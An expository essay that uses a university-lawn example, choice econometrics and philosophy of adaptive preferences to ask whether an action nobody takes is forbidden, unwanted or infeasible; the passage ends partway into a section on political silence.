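# Prohibition, disinterest or infeasibility as explanations of actions people never take

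## Why a record of behaviour cannot say why an action is missing

An action that nobody in a community ever takes may be missing for any of three reasons. A rule may forbid it (prohibition), people may be free to do it but prefer something else (disinterest), or they may be unable to do it or never notice that they could (infeasibility). An observer who knows only what people do has trouble telling these reasons apart, because the visible result is the same. Economists face this problem when a product goes unsold, and lawyers face it when they ask whether a custom is binding. People who build machines that learn values from human behaviour face it too, because the machines have to interpret what people don't do.

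A newcomer to a university sits on a bench beside a large lawn between the library and the lecture halls. Cutting across the lawn would save a minute or two, but in a week the newcomer counts 1,000 people walking round it and nobody crossing. Perhaps the university bans walking on the grass and everyone else knows it. Perhaps the grass is always wet and people prefer to keep their shoes dry. Or perhaps there is a ha-ha along the far side, a ditch with a sunken wall designed to be hidden from a distance, and it is too wide to jump.

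A walker's menu is the set of options they can choose from on a given occasion, such as following the path, crossing the grass or going back to the library. A preference ranks the options on the menu. A rule, whether moral, social or legal, forbids an option however high it ranks. The ditch takes crossing the grass off the menu, while the wet grass puts it low in the ranking. The ban leaves it on the menu, possibly at the top of the ranking, but the walker still goes round.

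An explanation is identifiable from a kind of data if no rival explanation predicts the same data. The newcomer's data are counts of people on a path, and these would be the same whether everyone obeyed a ban or nobody could cross a ditch.

### Eight combinations

Someone crosses the lawn only if crossing is possible, they want to cross more than they want the alternatives, and no rule they follow forbids it. Each condition can hold or fail, so there are eight combinations.

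| Can the walker cross? | Would the walker rather cross, rules aside? | Do the walker's rules leave crossing open? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Crosses |
| Yes | Yes | No | Goes round: ban |
| Yes | No | Yes | Goes round: distaste |
| No | Yes | Yes | Goes round: ditch |
| Yes | No | No | Goes round: distaste and ban |
| No | Yes | No | Goes round: ditch and ban |
| No | No | Yes | Goes round: ditch and distaste |
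| No | No | No | Goes round: all three |

A walker who fears a fine would, on balance, rather go round, so the ban can look like a distaste. The words "rules aside" mean considering what the walker would choose if the rule did not exist, which separates prohibition from disinterest, at least in theory.

An empty lawn rules out only the top row, in which no cause is at work. Four of the remaining seven rows have more than one cause, any one of which would be enough to keep people off the lawn. For example, a university may put up a sign banning people from crossing even though a ditch already prevents them. The 1,000 walkers may also belong in different rows. One may be obeying the ban, while another dislikes mud and a third uses a wheelchair. The newcomer therefore can't conclude from the empty lawn that there is a single reason why nobody crosses.

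Michie, van Stralen and West (2011) based the model of behaviour in *The behaviour change wheel* on two earlier lists of conditions like this one. The first came from a 1991 meeting of behavioural theorists in the United States, who agreed on three conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for a voluntary act: the skill to do it, a strong intention to do it, and no obstacle in the surroundings that makes it impossible. The second is means, opportunity and motive, which prosecutors in American criminal trials customarily try to show, although the law does not generally require them to prove a motive. Both lists divide possibility into what the person can do and what the surroundings allow, and neither includes rules as a separate condition. A criminal court hardly needs that condition, because its cases start with an alleged breach. But when nobody commits an act, the rule against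 it may be the whole explanation, so rules need a separate condition here.

### What a thousand walkers are worth

The yes-or-no table treats every explanation as all or nothing, but distaste rarely is. Someone who dislikes wet grass may still cross it when late. So it helps to ask how probable the newcomer's record is under each explanation.

If nobody can cross the ditch, the probability that none of 1,000 walkers crosses it is 1. The probability is also 1 if crossing is banned and everyone obeys.

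Distaste can be modelled with the logistic, a standard formula for choice between two options, in which the chance that a walker crosses is 1/(1+e^d). Here d is the strength of the distaste, measured as how much more appealing the path is than the grass, relative to how much people's inclinations vary from one walk to the next. At d = 0 the two are equally attractive and half the walkers cross. As d grows, the chance of a crossing falls quickly.

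| Strength of distaste, d | Chance that one walker crosses | Crossings to expect among 1,000 | Probability of no crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 119 | about 1 in 10⁵⁵ |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 6.7 | 0.0012 |
| 8 | 0.00034 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.045 | 0.96 |

The last column is the chance that one walker stays off the grass, raised to the power of 1,000, assuming the walkers decide independently. The newcomer's week is practically impossible with a distaste of 2 but to be expected with a distaste of 10.

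By Bayes' rule, the odds between two explanations after the count equal the odds before it, multiplied by the ratio of the count's probabilities under the two explanations. If the newcomer starts out thinking a perfectly obeyed ban and a distaste of 2 equally likely, the count multiplies the odds on the ban by about 10⁵⁵. Against a distaste of 10, the factor is 1/0.96, or about 1.05, and even odds become 51 to 49. Between the ban and the ditch, the factor is exactly 1, so a week on the bench should leave the newcomer's odds between those two unchanged.

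Perfect obedience is a strong assumption. If one walker in a hundred ignores the ban, the chance of a week with no crossings drops to about 0.00004, so seeing none is evidence against a loosely kept rule much as it is against a mild distaste. A few crossings would not show whether there is a ban either, because a ban that one walker in a hundred ignores and a distaste of about 4.6 with no ban both predict one crossing in a hundred.

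### Why "never" means "not yet seen"

The same arithmetic, run backwards, gives an upper limit on how common an unobserved act could be. If each walker crosses with probability p, then n walkers all stay off with probability (1−p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ln(1−p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1−p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Under what statisticians call the rule of three, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0 to about 3/n after n independent trials with no cases.

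In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients. Some surgeons were then reporting series of keyhole operations without a single death or complication. For the lawn, 3/1,000 means that as many as three in every thousand walkers might be willing to cross. If 20,000 people pass in a term, there could be as many as 60 crossings.

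If distaste is the explanation, a rate below 0.003 requires a d of at least about 5.8. Each tenfold increase in the number of walkers would raise that minimum by 2.3. By watching longer, the newcomer therefore learns that any distaste at work must be stronger than the first week showed, but can never rule distaste out, because a still stronger distaste fits any finite count.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) uses a medical example from earlier work that shows how loose the limit can be. An old contrast agent for X-rays causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. Doctors give a new agent to 167 patients, and none reacts. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the new agent's risk at 3/167, or 1.8%. This is twelve times the known risk of the old agent, so the clean record does not rule out that the new agent is much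 worse.

The paper also describes an experimental programme that screened newborns for rare metabolic disorders and produced its first positive after roughly 13,000 correct negatives. The baby was the daughter of one of the paper's three authors. If the test could never give a false alarm, she was certainly ill, but the clean record showed only that it had not given one so far. The paper estimates the false-alarm rate at 1 in 14,000, based on what doctors knew about such tests. Because only about 1 baby in 250,000 has the disorder, even with that low rate she had only about a 5% chance of being ill.

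The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and the sample is fair. A thousand passes by the same forty lecturers provide much less evidence than passes by a thousand different people. Some zeros also result from how the data were collected. *Missing data as data* (Basiri and Brunsdon, 2022) describes burglary counts that come from insurance claims. Poor households often have no insurance, so their burglaries are missing from the data and their streets look safe. Similarly, the newcomer goes home at six, so if students run across the lawn at midnight, the action is happening unobserved and there is no absence to explain.

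### Why more watching does not help

A larger sample would not break the tie between the ban and the ditch. Econometricians call the study of such problems identification. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of the term's many uses, starts from what one could know with unlimited data of the type one has. If two answers to a question imply the same data even then, no method of estimation can choose between them, so the question of identification comes before any statistics. Dufour and Hsiao (2008), in *identification*, an entry in an economics dictionary, call two such answers observationally equivalent.

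Lewbel traces the textbook case to the economist Philip Wright, who pointed out in 1915 that an apparent demand curve for pig iron was actually a supply curve. It sloped upward, as if buyers wanted more iron as its price rose, because shifts in demand had traced out the supply curve. Each sale depends on both buyers and sellers, so more sales from the same market would only have added points to the same misleading line.

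The same thing happens in less extreme cases than the ditch and the ban, such as when walkers could cross but never think of it. Bhattacharya and Martin (2026), in *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare*, work through an example in which only a share L of consumers considers a product, so the demand formula is the logistic one multiplied by L. On the lawn, that makes the crossing rate L/(1+e^d). Suppose every walker notices the shortcut and has a distaste d of 10. The crossing rate is then 0.000045. It is the same if the distaste is only 2 but just one walker in about 2,600 notices the shortcut. If each walker passes once, any count the newcomer could make has the same probability in both cases, even if it includes crossings.

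Bhattacharya and Martin prove a general equivalence between overlooking an option and disliking it, which does not depend on the logistic formula. They start with consumers who each overlook some of the options. They rescale the values of the options each consumer does consider to between 0 and 1, keeping the order the same, and give every overlooked option a value between −2 and −1. A consumer who weighs all the options using these values will never pick a formerly overlooked one, and will choose exactly as before among the rest. This works at every combination of prices and income, provided that each consumer always considers the same options. Without some further assumption about what people can dislike, even an economist with a complete set of demand curves, which is far more data than the newcomer has, could not tell whether a consumer never looked at an option or looked at it and always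 disliked it.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) gives a bound on how often a guesser in this position must be wrong. The paper is about a language model that draws on somebody's diaries to advise on a personal decision, but the argument applies to records in general. Suppose two worlds produce the same records with the same probabilities but call for different answers. Any procedure that works only from the record must then give each answer with the same probability in both worlds, because nothing in its input differs. If it answers "ban" 70% of the time, it is right 70% of the time in the world with the ban and at most 30% of the time in the world with the ditch. The two success rates cannot add up to more than 100%, so in at least one of the worlds the procedure is wrong at least half the time, which is no better than a coin toss.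 If a third world has the same record but calls for a third answer, because crossing has never occurred to anybody there, the worst-case error rate is at least two in three.

More observations of the same kind do not change the bound. But it is a bound on the worst case, and a newcomer who knows that most nearby universities forbid walking on the grass can guess "ban" and will usually be right. That success comes from knowledge of other universities, and the count from the bench does not improve it. Alpay and Alpay list what could distinguish the explanations: a reliable statement from the person concerned, an intervention, or a justified reason to exclude one of the worlds. For human conduct, the obvious sources of evidence are choices under changed circumstances, sanctions and testimony.

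### Where the explanations part

If the newcomer only wanted to forecast next week's traffic, the cause would hardly matter, because a ban, a ditch and a strong distaste would all lead to the same forecast of an empty lawn. Some larger questions can also be answered without knowing the cause. Bhattacharya and Martin show that an economist can work out how much a tax on cars would cost buyers without knowing whether a slow-selling model is unpopular or unknown, as long as the tax does not change which cars people consider.

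The explanations give different forecasts once something about the lawn changes. If the university fills in the ditch, people will start crossing only if the ditch was what kept them off. Repealing the ban affects only people whom the ban was holding back. Suppose instead that the university pays people enough to cross that a distaste of 10 falls to 2. If distaste was the only thing keeping people off, about 119 of the next 1,000 walkers will cross. If the ditch was stopping them, no payment will get anyone across. Under a ban, the result depends on why people obey, because a payment can outweigh the fear of a small fine but may not sway someone who thinks the rule is right.

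The same pattern appears in inverse reinforcement learning, where researchers try to infer a reward function (a score for how desirable each act or situation is) from observed behaviour. Amin and Singh note in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that infinitely many reward functions can fit what an agent does in one fixed environment, and show that a few well-chosen changes of environment can remove much of the ambiguity.

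A change that produces no crossings is harder to interpret, because in four rows of the table two or three causes operate together. Where there is both a ditch and a ban, filling in the ditch leaves the lawn as empty as before. The ditch did matter, since it alone would have kept everybody on the path if the university had repealed the ban first, but an observer might conclude that it never did.

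## Infeasible actions, which were never among the options

A ditch too wide to jump is the plainest example of infeasibility, because anyone can confirm it by measuring. Here, an action also counts as infeasible if a person lacks the skill or money for it, never had the chance to do it, has never heard of it, or didn't think of it.

### Five degrees

| Degree | On the lawn | What an observer can check without asking |
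|---|---|---|
| Physically impossible | The ditch is ten metres wide and has no bridge | The width of the ditch |
| Beyond the person's skill or means | A good jumper could clear the ditch, but this walker can't | How far the walker jumps elsewhere, if they ever jump |
| No occasion | A footbridge opens only on Sundays, and the walker comes on weekdays | The bridge's opening hours and the walker's timetable |
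| Unknown to the person | The bridge stands behind a hedge, and the walker has never heard of it | Whether the walker has ever been where the bridge is visible |
| Known but not considered | The walker once saw the bridge but follows the path without thinking | Very little; eye movements give a hint |

Width, skill and opening hours determine the walker's menu. Ignorance and inattention don't change the menu, since the walker could still cross the bridge today, but they shrink the consideration set, the part of the menu that a person notices and weighs. Anyone who wants people to cross needs to know whether they lack the option or just haven't considered it. A signpost is enough for a walker who has never heard of the bridge, but it won't help one who has no bridge and can't jump across.

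An observer can establish the physical facts unaided, and can also establish whether someone had the opportunity to act if somebody kept the right records, but often nobody did. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues, 2021) gives several examples from economics. A researcher studying where students enrol may not know which colleges admitted them, and one studying how patients choose a hospital may not know which hospitals the doctor offered. Better records would fill these gaps. But even a complete sales record wouldn't show which personal computers a buyer knew about, though a researcher can be sure the buyer didn't know every model on sale.

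Skill is harder to check than width, because a walker who never jumps may jump badly or have no interest in jumping. Attention is even harder to check. Laboratories can track people's eye movements and websites can log the pages they open, but Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021), in *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, treat such measures only as correlates of consideration, since a person can look at an option without weighing it. Asking people can also mislead, because they sometimes call an act impossible when they mean it is forbidden.

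### When the analyst has the wrong menu

Most statistical work on choice follows a method that the economist Daniel McFadden set out in 1974, which assumes that the analyst knows each person's menu. On that assumption every choice is informative, because the person must have preferred the option they took to everything else on the list. Manski (1977), in *The structure of random utility models*, dealt with the more common situation in which the analyst does not know the menu. The probability that someone picks option j is then a sum over all the menus they might have had:

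P(j) = Σ π(C) × P(j | C)

The probability that a person picks j is the sum of π(C)P(j | C) over all menus C, where π(C) is the probability that the person is choosing from menu C and P(j | C) is the probability that they pick j from it. If nobody ever picks j, the sum is zero. This happens both when nobody has j on their menu and when everybody has it and turns it down.

An analyst who wrongly assumes that everyone has every option available is left with only disinterest as an explanation. Suppose there are three ways from the library to the lecture halls: the path, a cloister along one side of the lawn, and the bridge behind the hedge. Of 1,000 walkers, 600 take the path and 400 the cloister, and nobody has heard of the bridge. With three options, the logistic formula sets the distaste for the bridge, relative to the path, equal to the logarithm of the ratio of path users to bridge users.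 That ratio is 600 divided by zero, so the analyst gets an infinite distaste. Even if up to 3 in 1,000 walkers might use the bridge, as the rule of three suggests, the distaste is at least 5.3.

Now a porter mentions the bridge to 50 of the walkers, and 40 of them start using it.

| Whom the analyst counts | Path | Cloister | Bridge | Estimated distaste for the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000, before the porter speaks | 600 | 400 | 0 | infinite |
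| All 1,000, afterwards | 576 | 384 | 40 | 2.7 |
| Only the 50 who know of the bridge | 6 | 4 | 40 | −1.9 |

A negative distaste means that people like the option. Those who know about the bridge prefer it to the path by more than six to one, but the full count makes it look like the least attractive of the three routes.

The infinite estimate comes from the formula as well as the menu. Barseghyan, Molinari and Thirkettle (2019), in *Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration*, point out that the mixed logit, a widely used extension of the logistic formula, generally gives every option some chance of being picked. A model in which people overlook some options can allow for an option that nobody takes.

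Abaluck and Adams-Prassl produced the same mistake in a laboratory experiment with real choices, where they knew which options each person had. They had 149 Yale students make 50 choices each among goods from the university bookshop. Each screen had only some of the ten goods, and the researchers showed some goods less often than others. When one of the less frequent goods did appear, students were, at equal prices, about 1.4 times as likely to pick it as the benchmark good. An analysis that assumed all ten goods were always on the screen estimated that they were only a quarter as likely to pick it as the benchmark. It also put the students' dislike of high prices at less than a third of its true strength, because the researchers had shown goods more often when their prices were high.

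When analysts estimate people's tastes from their choices, including options a person didn't have distorts the estimates more than leaving out options they did have. Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2020), in *A Survey of Preference Estimation with Unobserved Choice Set Heterogeneity*, explain that, under the logistic formula, an analyst can still estimate tastes correctly from only some of the options each person had. They recommend using options that the same person chose at other times, or that similar people chose, since those must have been available. This is sound advice for estimating how much people like the things they buy, but a list of past choices never includes an action that nobody takes. An analyst who follows the advice won't call such an action disliked, but only because the analysis leaves it out.

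### Taking an option away

One way to find out whether people noticed an option is to remove it and see whether they behave differently. In *Revealed Attention*, Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012) make this test exact. In their model, a person considers some of the options on a menu and picks the best of those according to a fixed ranking. They make one assumption about which options the person considers, which is that removing an unconsidered option from the menu doesn't change that set.

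Suppose a walker always takes the cloister, but switches to the path after the university dismantles the bridge. If the walker had not noticed the bridge, they would be considering the same routes as before and would still take the cloister. So they must have noticed it, and since they took the cloister anyway, they prefer the cloister to the bridge. They may have switched because the cloister door is next to where the bridge stood, and with the bridge gone they no longer look that way and overlook the door.

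Marketing researchers call this pattern the attraction effect. Adding a decoy, a product that hardly anyone wants, can make buyers switch between the other products. Under the assumption about Γ, a buyer who switches back when the shop withdraws the decoy must have seen it and rejected it. The test can therefore show that people knew about some options nobody ever takes and preferred something else.

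Usually, though, removing an option that nobody takes changes nothing, and the test gives no result. The walker may have compared the bridge with the cloister and liked it less, or may never have noticed the bridge. Either way, the walker keeps to the cloister when the bridge is removed. Masatlioglu and colleagues show that if removing an unchosen option never changes what someone chooses, an observer can't tell whether the person weighs every option or only ever notices the one they take.

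Removing options can sometimes prove that people noticed an action they never take and turned it down, but it can never prove that they overlooked it. Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that choices can show that a person overlooked an option only if other choices show that the person prefers it to what they took. Those other choices must include an occasion when the person picked the option, and there is no such occasion for an action never taken.

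Even a positive result depends on the assumption about Γ, which may be false. A shopper facing a crowded shelf may notice a product only after the shop removes others that the shopper had also missed. People who never noticed a bridge may notice its demolition. Choices can also change without any change in attention. The economist Amartya Sen described a polite guest who takes an apple from a bowl of two but leaves the last one.

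An observer who knows more about what people pay attention to can infer more from their choices. Suppose a walker always considers at least two routes, and only the path and the bridge are open. The walker must then compare the two, so a walker who takes the path must prefer it to the bridge. But this inference depends on the observer already knowing that the walker has considered the bridge.

### Estimating attention from prices

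Researchers can't remove options from most markets, but prices change all the time. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl use these price changes to separate consideration from preference in Medicare Part D, the American public prescription-drug insurance programme for the elderly. Members can change plans every year, but hardly any do. They may dislike having to get used to a new plan, or they may never look at the alternatives.

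In the simplest version of the model, a member either ignores the enrolment period and keeps last year's plan, or compares all the plans. The probability that a member compares plans, μ, depends on the price of the current plan, p₀. A rival plan j with price pⱼ gets the share sⱼ = μ × sⱼ*, where sⱼ* is its share among members who compare plans. The share that stays with the current plan is s₀.

If everyone were awake, a rise in p₀ would increase the rival's share by exactly as much as an equal rise in pⱼ would increase the current plan's share. Standard models of choice have this symmetry because they assume that a dollar matters equally whichever plan charges it. When some members are asleep, a rise in p₀ has an extra effect: it wakes people up, and some of them move to the rival. A rise in pⱼ wakes nobody. Subtracting one response from the other cancels the ordinary comparison of prices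 and leaves only the waking:

(1/sⱼ) × (∂sⱼ/∂p₀ − ∂s₀/∂pⱼ) = (1/μ) × ∂μ/∂p₀

The left side contains only shares and their responses to prices, which an analyst can estimate from sales. The right side is the proportional change in the chance of waking. To get the level of μ from its changes, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl assume either that everyone would wake up if the current plan became expensive enough or that μ follows a logistic curve. The full model also allows members who are awake to overlook some plans, each with a probability that depends on its own features.

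The final sample had 79,286 members in 2008 and 2009, who could choose among about 12 plans on average. In any year, 93.7% of them kept their plan. A standard analysis, which assumes that members compared all the plans, can explain this only by a switching cost equivalent to $1,224, nearly as much as the average member spent on premiums and drugs in a year ($1,254). When the model allows for inattention, the cost falls to $287, so most of the apparent reluctance to switch was a failure to look at other plans. By its estimates, only 15% of members looked beyond their current plan in a given year, and the average member considered 1.97 plans.

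This is consistent with the proof by Bhattacharya and Martin that overlooking an option is equivalent to disliking it, because their proof assumes that each consumer considers the same options at every price, whereas Abaluck and Adams-Prassl rely on prices changing what people consider. If attention did not respond to price or to any other feature of the plans, the two responses would be equal however inattentive people were, and the method would not detect the inattention. The method also assumes that the hidden reasons why some people pay attention are unrelated to those why they like particular plans.

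The laboratory data can be used to test the method, because the researchers knew which goods each screen had shown. Without using that information, the method moved the seldom-shown good that had looked so unpopular back above the benchmark, though with a wide margin of error. It also estimated price sensitivity roughly correctly.

An analyst who makes weaker assumptions can draw fewer conclusions, but they are more credible. Barseghyan and colleagues studied 111,890 households that bought car insurance from one American company. Each chose a deductible, the part of a claim that the customer pays, of $100, $200, $250, $500 or $1,000. Going from $100 to $200 saved a household the same amount in premiums as going from $200 to $250. A household willing to risk an extra $100 for that saving should be even more willing to risk another $50 for the same saving, so $200 is almost never the best choice.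 Yet 15.2% of households chose it, more than chose $100 and $250 combined. Missing options easily explain this, since a household that never considered $250 might sensibly choose $200.

To estimate preferences, Barseghyan and colleagues assume only that every household considered at least three of the five deductibles, and they allow attention and preference to be related in any way. Because they assume so little about attention, their estimates are imprecise. To avoid a one-in-ten risk of losing $1,000, a household of average risk aversion might pay anything from $62 to $307 on top of the expected loss of $100. If they also assume that the number of deductibles a household considers is unrelated to its aversion to risk, they can conclude that at least 76% of households chose from fewer than five deductibles. They can't tell whether a household ignored a deductible or a sales agent never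 quoted it.

More recent work uses repeated choices by the same people. Aguiar and Kashaev (2025), in *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets*, recover households' hidden menus and tastes together from their purchases over time, if the record is long or the number of possible menus is small. In data on breakfast cereals, they find that ignoring hidden menus biases estimates of people's tastes. Accounting for hidden menus matters less for forecasting. Jagabathula, Mitrofanov and Vulcano (2019), in *Demand Estimation under Uncertain Consideration Sets*, find that models with a consideration stage predict sales better than ordinary ones when firms have faulty information about what was on offer and the faults differ between the data used to fit the model and the data used to test it. Otherwise they have no particular advantage.

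All of these methods need more than a record of behaviour. The Medicare study needed a list of the plans on offer and prices that varied, and the insurance study needed the price of every deductible that a household did not choose. The newcomer on the bench has neither a list of routes nor anything like a price. The econometrics of attention also works best on options that a few people take, and is almost no use for options that nobody takes. The Medicare formula divides by the rival's share, and the chance that people notice a particular plan can't be worked out if nobody buys that plan at any price. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl left out every plan with less than 1.5% of its state's market, to keep the computation manageable.

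### Ruinous costs and skills not worth learning

Even with full information, some acts are hard to classify. Suppose an operation costs $200,000, and a family could pay for it only by selling their house. If they go without the operation, this is disinterest by the definitions used here, though the word sounds odd, because the operation was possible and they preferred to keep the house. The operation is infeasible for their neighbours, who rent, have $40,000 in savings and can't borrow.

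The hospital's records look the same for both families, but a loan would give the tenants an option they had lacked, while giving the homeowners only another way to pay a price they have already refused. Economists often skip this distinction. Barseghyan and colleagues, for instance, count a tight budget among the things that may keep a deductible out of a household's choice set, whether the household could not find the money or simply ruled the option out as too expensive. Treating these cases alike is reasonable for predicting insurance sales but misleading for learning what people value, because the homeowners' refusal is evidence of how much they value the house, while the tenants' going without the operation shows only that they lacked the money. It is also possible that the homeowners never seriously thought of selling, in which case the operation was outside their consideration set.

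Skills raise a similar problem. Many of the walkers could learn to vault a moderately wide ditch with a pole in a few months, but none has, because the path adds only a minute or two to their walk. Vaulting the ditch this afternoon is infeasible for them, while taking lessons is feasible but unappealing. A claim that people can't do something should therefore say by when. A large prize for vaulting the ditch today would produce no vaulters, but the same prize announced a year ahead might produce dozens. Walkers whom no training could help would still take the path.

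Masatlioglu and colleagues likewise allow that overlooking an option can partly reflect a preference, because a person may decide what to look into by weighing the likely benefit against the effort. But this applies only to people who knew there was something to look into, so a walker who has never heard of vaulting has not decided against lessons.

A prohibition can also be the reason someone never learns a skill. If the university bans walking on the grass, a law-abiding student has no reason to cross the ditch and never learns to vault. An observer who tests the student's jumping will correctly find that the student can't get across, but may never discover that the ban is the reason.

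## Unwanted actions, which were open but held no appeal

Suppose the lawn has no ditch and no ban, and everyone knows it. If the thousand walkers have thought of crossing and still go round, disinterest is the only explanation left. They may still have very different attitudes to the grass, which would show if the university closed the path for repairs.

### Four forms of disinterest

| Form | Why the walker keeps to the path | What the walker does if the path closes |
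|---|---|---|
| Aversion | Hates having wet shoes | Makes a long detour by road or misses the lecture |
| Better alternative | Doesn't mind the grass, but the path is smoother | Crosses the grass at once |
| Indifference | Doesn't care, and goes where the others go | Crosses if the others do |
| Habit | Chose the path years ago and no longer thinks about it | Stops at the barrier and has to choose again |

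The logistic formula can't distinguish aversion to the grass from preference for a better alternative, because d measures only the difference in value between the path and the grass. Suppose missing the lecture has a value of 0. One walker values getting there by the path at 15 and across the grass at 5, while another values the same routes at 2 and −8. Both have a distaste of 10, so neither is likely ever to cross while the path is open. When it closes, the first walker must choose between crossing, at 5, and missing the lecture, at 0, and crosses with a probability of 0.993. The second must choose between −8 and 0, and crosses about once in 3,000 times.

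Indifference alone can't explain why nobody crosses a lawn, since indifferent walkers would cross it half the time. If a thousand walkers all stay on the path, something must lead them to prefer it, such as seeing everyone else there.

Habit is close to infeasibility, because crossing the lawn is no longer in a habitual walker's consideration set. Avoiding the lawn still counts as disinterest if the walker would choose the path again on reflection. But if the university has drained the lawn since the walker last thought about it, they may be overlooking a route they would now prefer.

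### Two tempting arguments

Someone who sees people leave an option alone year after year may reason like this:

1. They could have done it.
2. Nothing stopped them.
3. People who can do something, and whom nothing stops, do it if they want to.
4. They never did it.
5. So they didn't want to.

The conclusion that people didn't want to take an action follows from the premises, but a record of behaviour can't show that they were able to take it or that nothing stopped them. People also don't always do what they want when nothing stops them, because they overlook options and want to do some things only in company. For example, 200 students might each be happy to join a picnic on the lawn but not want to sit there alone, so nobody picnics. The conclusion is also weaker than it sounds, because "didn't want to" can mean only that they wanted something else more.

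A stronger argument starts where that one ends:

1. They don't want to do it.
2. If a rule or a barrier were holding them back, they would want to do it.
3. So no rule or barrier is at work.

An observer may have good evidence that people don't want to do something, such as their sincere answers, but this doesn't show that they could do it. People don't necessarily want whatever a barrier keeps from them. If a lawn has a ditch across it, some walkers may stay off because they dislike wet grass, and the ditch makes no difference to them while the grass is wet. A more serious possibility is that the ditch is the reason people don't want to cross.

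### The fox and the grapes

In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster used the story to explain what he called adaptive preferences in *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants* (1982), an essay he reworked for his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*. Elster thinks that wanting many things one can't have creates a tension that is hard to live with, and that the drive to reduce it can change what a person wants without their noticing. The fox then sincerely doesn't want the grapes, but only because he can't reach them.

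Elster was criticizing utilitarianism, which judges social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. On that view, the fox loses nothing by being kept away from the grapes, since it thinks they are sour. But the fox thinks so only because it can't reach them, so its lack of interest is a poor justification for keeping them out of reach.

People can give up on something without having an adaptive preference. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, defines a fox's preference as adaptive only if the fox has come to think that it wouldn't want the grapes even if it could have them. Enoch points out that a fox might instead leave to find other food while still believing the grapes are sweet, or decide that they aren't worth the climb, and in both cases it would still like grapes.

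An observer can also mistake contentment for a lack of interest in the alternative. Enoch cites work by the philosopher Peter Railton on people with a permanent colostomy, who have adapted to it and are happier than they had expected to be, but would still rather live without it.

Elster's fox stops wanting grapes it physically can't reach, but a rule may have the opposite effect. Elster also describes people who want something because they can't have it, so a ban could make the lawn more attractive. Enoch discusses how social rules might shape what people want, using John Stuart Mill's example of women who freely entered polygamous marriages in Mormon communities. A woman who becomes a man's third wife may prefer this to staying single in her community, but it doesn't follow that she would prefer it to living in a more equal society. She may have adapted her preferences to her circumstances,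 hold false beliefs, or be making the best of bad options, and Enoch thinks it would be extremely hard to find out which.

### Telling adaptation from a deliberate change

People can also change their wants on purpose, which Elster calls character planning. If an employee who fails to get a promotion comes to feel, without knowing why, that the job wasn't worth having, that is adaptation. If they recognise their frustration and set out to enjoy the free time that a humbler job allows, that is character planning. Elster objects to adaptation because it happens without the person's awareness, but thinks that planning can leave people as much in charge of their wants as before.

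Either way, the employee no longer wants the promotion. Elster concedes that direct evidence of how a want formed is usually unavailable, but he suggests some indirect signs. Adaptation tends to make people think less of the options they can't have, while planning makes them think more of the ones they can. Adaptation also tends to leave people wanting even less than they could get.

A more exact sign is a reversal in how someone ranks two options. A person who loses access to both may stop caring which is better, but has no good reason to reverse the ranking. Elster imagines someone who, while free, would rather be a free civilian than a prisoner in a concentration camp, and a prisoner rather than a guard. Inside the camp, the same person comes to rank guard first, free civilian second and prisoner last. Elster tentatively proposes that the reversal of guard and civilian is a sign that the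 person didn't form the new preference autonomously.

Two further checks help to rule adaptation in or out. A farm worker who moves to the city and comes to prefer it may have learned what city life is like, or may have become resigned to it. Moving back to the country should reverse the preference if it came from resignation, but not if it came from learning. This check isn't conclusive, because preferences formed by addiction don't reverse easily either. The second check is whether people know that they are free both to do something and not to do it. If they do, a lack of choice can't explain their preference.

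In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) argues that Elster never draws a clear line between adaptation and planning. Elster calls adaptation causal, but planning has causes too. He also calls it unconscious, but so is the onset of hunger, and nobody thinks hunger threatens autonomy. Elster also says that drives produce adaptation, while planning comes from preferences about what to prefer. Colburn counters with an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, in which a wife wants to be obedient, and this wish unconsciously suppresses her wish not to wash the dishes.

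Colburn proposes that a preference is adaptive only if its explanation stays hidden from the person who has it. The fox can hardly go on thinking "these grapes are sour because I can't reach them", whereas a Stoic who has learned to like plain food can say exactly why he likes it. If Colburn is right, one could test whether a preference is adaptive by telling people where it came from and seeing whether they keep it.

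Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, argues that character planning leaves people's preferences coherent, while sour grapes doesn't. As Colburn explains it, the fox turns against these grapes without reconsidering what it likes about grapes in general. This suggests a test that an observer could run without asking anybody. If students who avoid the university lawn because "grass is unpleasant" cut across the park on their way home, their dislike probably has more to do with the university than with grass.

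Most of these signs depend on knowing what people wanted earlier or what they do elsewhere. Someone who has lived beside the ditch since childhood may never have wanted to cross it, in which case there is no change to find.

Adaptation can also make people complain more when things improve. Elster cites *The American Soldier*, a study of the United States Army during the Second World War, which found more frustration about promotion in the branches where promotion was more likely. Perhaps soldiers with no prospects had stopped wanting promotion, and a real chance revived the want. The sociologist Robert Merton instead attributed the frustration to excessive hopes raised by frequent promotions. A surge of complaints after a barrier is removed is therefore consistent with adaptation but doesn't prove it.

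### Complaints that nobody makes

For much of the 1960s and 1970s, American political scientists argued over what it means when people stay silent on an issue. In *Who Governs?* (1961), Robert Dahl studied public decisions in New Haven, Connecticut, to see who got their way, and found that different people prevailed on different issues. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that this method misses every issue that never comes up for decision.

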